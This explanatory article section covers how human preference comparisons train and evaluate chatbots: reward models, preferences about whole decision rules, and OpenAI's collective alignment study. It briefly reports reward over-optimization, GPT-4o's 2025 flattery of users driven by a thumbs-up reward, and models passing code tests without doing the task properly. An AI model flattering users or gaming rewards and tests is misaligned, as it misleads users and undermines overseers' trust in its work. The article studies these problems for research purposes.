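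Developers can also collect absolute verdicts, as Fang and colleagues did by labeling whether each response met a low standard and a high one. But if people supply the labels, a pass in 2023 won't mean the same as a pass in 2024. Chen and colleagues found that most of this drift can be removed if people keep judging a fixed set of old models. They estimated each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which cut the average model's trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

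Comparisons can also include an option that sets the scale's zero. If annotators compare responses with "I don't know", any response that scores lower is worse than no answer. In a wiki survey, "do nothing" could serve the same purpose. But this depends on judges noticing errors, because an annotator who doesn't check a treaty's date will still prefer a confident wrong answer.

### Responses that nobody compared

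Since a reward model can score any text, reinforcement learning can find high-scoring kinds that no annotator has seen.

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses at 0 but mistakenly gives 10 to one kind that the original language model writes once in a million responses. Annotators who make 40,000 comparisons read 80,000 responses, so there is about an 8% chance that they see one of this kind. The table applies the e^(βr) formula for ideal training, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts.

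| β | How often the trained model writes the peculiar response |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

An error this rare would almost never show up in a test on held-out comparisons, yet it can take over the trained model.

Such errors are likely because a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two responses politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the second, which is longer and names the words it can't interpret. A reward model could learn from this that longer or more detailed responses are better. But the annotator's written explanation was that the first response seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the concern in English. Preferring length and preferring courtesy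 lead to the same choice for this pair, but they lead to different choices once training has made responses much longer than any the annotators read.

Researchers call this problem reward over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized harder against a small reward model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. The setting was artificial, since the "true" preferences came from another network, but it let the researchers measure a decline that would have been expensive to track with people.

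Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the reward that had been limiting flattery. Because users were rating single answers, the problem isn't specific to comparisons and can arise with any reward learned from people's approval.

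The problem remains open in 2026, but developers can limit it. The penalty for drifting from the original model helps, and so does collecting new judgments of the model's latest responses, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Checking mathematics and code with programs avoids extrapolating from human preferences, but a model can still learn to pass the tests without doing the task properly.

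### Preferences about the whole rule

Each comparison in RLHF concerns one prompt, but training produces a model that answers every prompt. Flanigan and Si use the term "decision rule" for anything that assigns a decision to every possible case. Some properties people want from a rule, such as fairness between groups, depend on how it treats all the cases together.

Their main illustration is a runaway trolley that must hit one of two groups of people. To adapt it, suppose there are two kinds of accident, equally common, and in each the trolley must hit either a member of group A or a member of group B. Group A makes up 60% of the town. A resident wants the harm to fall on the two groups in proportion to their size, and values a rule like this:

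value = −[(a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.4)²]

Here a and b are the shares of the harm that fall on A and B. A rule with exactly the right shares would have a value of 0, the highest possible.

| What the rule does | Harm to A | Harm to B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits A in both accidents | 100% | 0% | −0.32 |
| Hits A in one and B in the other | 50% | 50% | −0.02 |
| Hits B in both accidents | 0% | 100% | −0.72 |

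The resident clearly prefers a rule that divides the harm. Now ask only about the first accident. The right answer depends on the second:

1. If the rule hits B in the second accident, hitting A in the first is better by 0.70.
2. If the rule hits A in the second accident, hitting B in the first is better by 0.30.
3. The question doesn't mention the second accident. A resident who gives both possibilities equal weight will lean toward hitting A, by an average of 0.20.
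4. The same reasoning applies when someone asks about the second accident, so the resident leans toward hitting A there too.

A Bradley–Terry model can fit these answers perfectly by scoring "hit A" above "hit B" in both accidents. The rule with the highest total score then always hits A. The resident asked for proportional harm, but this rule puts all of it on one group. Collecting more answers wouldn't fix the problem, and it doesn't show up in the model's fit.

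If the two groups are the same size, the preference doesn't show up in the answers, because hitting A is better by 0.50 in one situation and worse by 0.50 in the other. Flanigan and Si prove that this holds generally. When a priority favors each option equally strongly, depending on what the rule does elsewhere, removing it from the person's values changes at most how noisy their answers are. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can distinguish a person who ignores that priority from one who cares about almost nothing else.

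The damage can be large. In another of their examples, a person dividing two goods between two people puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favoring a relative. Sharing the goods equally has a value of 0.95. But the comparisons reveal only the wish to favor the relative, so the learned rule gives the relative both goods, which has a value of 0.10.

The proof applies only to exact cancellation. Other preferences about the whole rule affect the comparisons, but a model that assumes one score per response misrepresents them, as it did with the 60% group. Sometimes no set of scores fits, and the person looks inconsistent or appears to have circular preferences. Flanigan and Si also show that the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are the special case in which every priority can be judged one case at a time and nobody is ever undecided.

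Flanigan and Si's proof depends on people weighing equally all the ways the rest of the rule might behave. A resident who knows that the town's trolleys nearly always hit members of B may answer with that in mind. The answers would then carry some information about fairness, but they would be advice on correcting the current rule and could be wrong for its replacement. Because the result is mathematical, it is unknown how often real preferences involve this kind of concern for fairness, although Flanigan and Si point to a large body of research showing that people care about fair shares and equal treatment.

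For a chatbot, equal treatment is probably the most familiar case. Suppose one user asks for a poem mocking the leader of one party, and another asks for the same about the leader of its rival. An annotator may not mind whether the chatbot writes such poems or refuses, as long as it does the same for both, but can't express that preference after seeing only the first request. Showing both requests together would help, and so would asking people directly what rule they want.

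### Judging responses or judging principles

The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 poll for OpenAI asked people to vote on statements about AI. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and also proposed rules. That summer the company reported a larger effort, in which people judged responses and researchers checked their judgments against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process:

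1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English.
2. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. For each prompt they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good response.
3. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same four responses according to the Model Spec.
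4. Researchers looked for the biggest gaps between the two rankings and drafted changes to the Spec, which then went through internal review.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of responses, random rankings would have reached 50%, so the agreement is substantial. But the figure measures agreement between people and one model applying the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people whatever the Spec contained. The Spec is also open to interpretation, and different readings of its principle that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" produce different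 rankings.

OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. A reasoning model proposed new wording and kept whatever raised agreement with the participants, and a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can cover many more judgments.

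OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) list the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. It turned down a popular proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because it risked large-scale individual targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which many participants supported, until it had done more research and product work. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 12, 2025 version of the Spec included improvements from this process.

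The decision on tailored political content shows why judgments of single responses aren't enough. One persuasive message to one voter may look harmless, but millions could amount to manipulation. Participants saw one prompt at a time and had no reason to consider the combined effect. OpenAI sensibly considered it for them, but in doing so the company decided where the public's judgments should stop counting. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted them. A vote on the proposed wording, as in a wiki survey, would have been an easy way to check.

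*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examines the criteria from the same study. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10 and could write their own, which gave about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The criteria show conflicts that a ranking hides. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for including relevant Islamic context.

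The researchers score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it satisfies and dividing by the highest possible total. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so one that 16 people rated 6 has a weight of 12, while one that a single person rated 6 has a weight of 6. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion has only one rating. A wiki survey would have put those criteria to a vote. The result is again one number per response, but a reader can see which criteria went into it and remove any they reject.

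The criteria predict choices, though not strongly. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new sets of three responses to 140 of the prompts. The response that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual pairwise judgments. The criteria ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking. The test was hard because two of the three responses were rewrites of the third, but the results still show that people's stated reasons can't replace their choices.

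Statements also cover subjects that comparisons rarely do. Bell and colleagues compared annotators' reasons for preferring one response over another with what participants in the PRISM study, before talking to any model, wrote about how AI should behave. The annotators mostly cared about direct, correct answers, while the PRISM participants wrote much more about tone, fairness and safety. This is probably because a model that already behaves well seldom gives annotators a harmful response to reject. As a model becomes safer, comparisons of its responses therefore provide less evidence about which safeguards people want to keep.

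Bell and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. People strongly preferred it to a constitution inferred from comparisons alone. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard tests, though the first put more emphasis on ethics and safety. People can like a list of principles without liking how a model trained on it behaves, so this is better evidence about which document they would endorse than about which chatbot they would want. Flanigan and Si propose a different combination, which they have not yet built. People would first state their priorities, and researchers would then use these to interpret their comparisons.

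### How much human comparisons count in 2026

Judging from what companies disclose, human comparisons now shape leading models less, and less directly, than they shaped InstructGPT. Companies don't publish how much of the training reward comes from each source. They increasingly use written documents to settle what a model should do in contested cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and presents studies like the 2025 one as a way for the public to give feedback on it. OpenAI is less willing to change the Spec's most authoritative rules in response to such feedback.

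AI judges can apply these documents to many more cases than people can. The 2025 study used hundreds of thousands of rankings to draft changes, far more than the employees who know the Spec's intended meaning could have produced.

People's preferences seem to affect style most directly. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant's tone, relevance and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. In January it had shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. Such feedback doesn't have to come from paired comparisons, and a preference for speed doesn't show whether users would accept the mistakes that may come with it.

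Comparisons also influence AI behavior indirectly, through AI judges. The judge in OpenAI's study was trained on human preference data before it applied the Spec, and many other judges start from language models with the same kind of training. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge still depends on earlier annotators' choices and on the assumptions used to turn those choices into scores.
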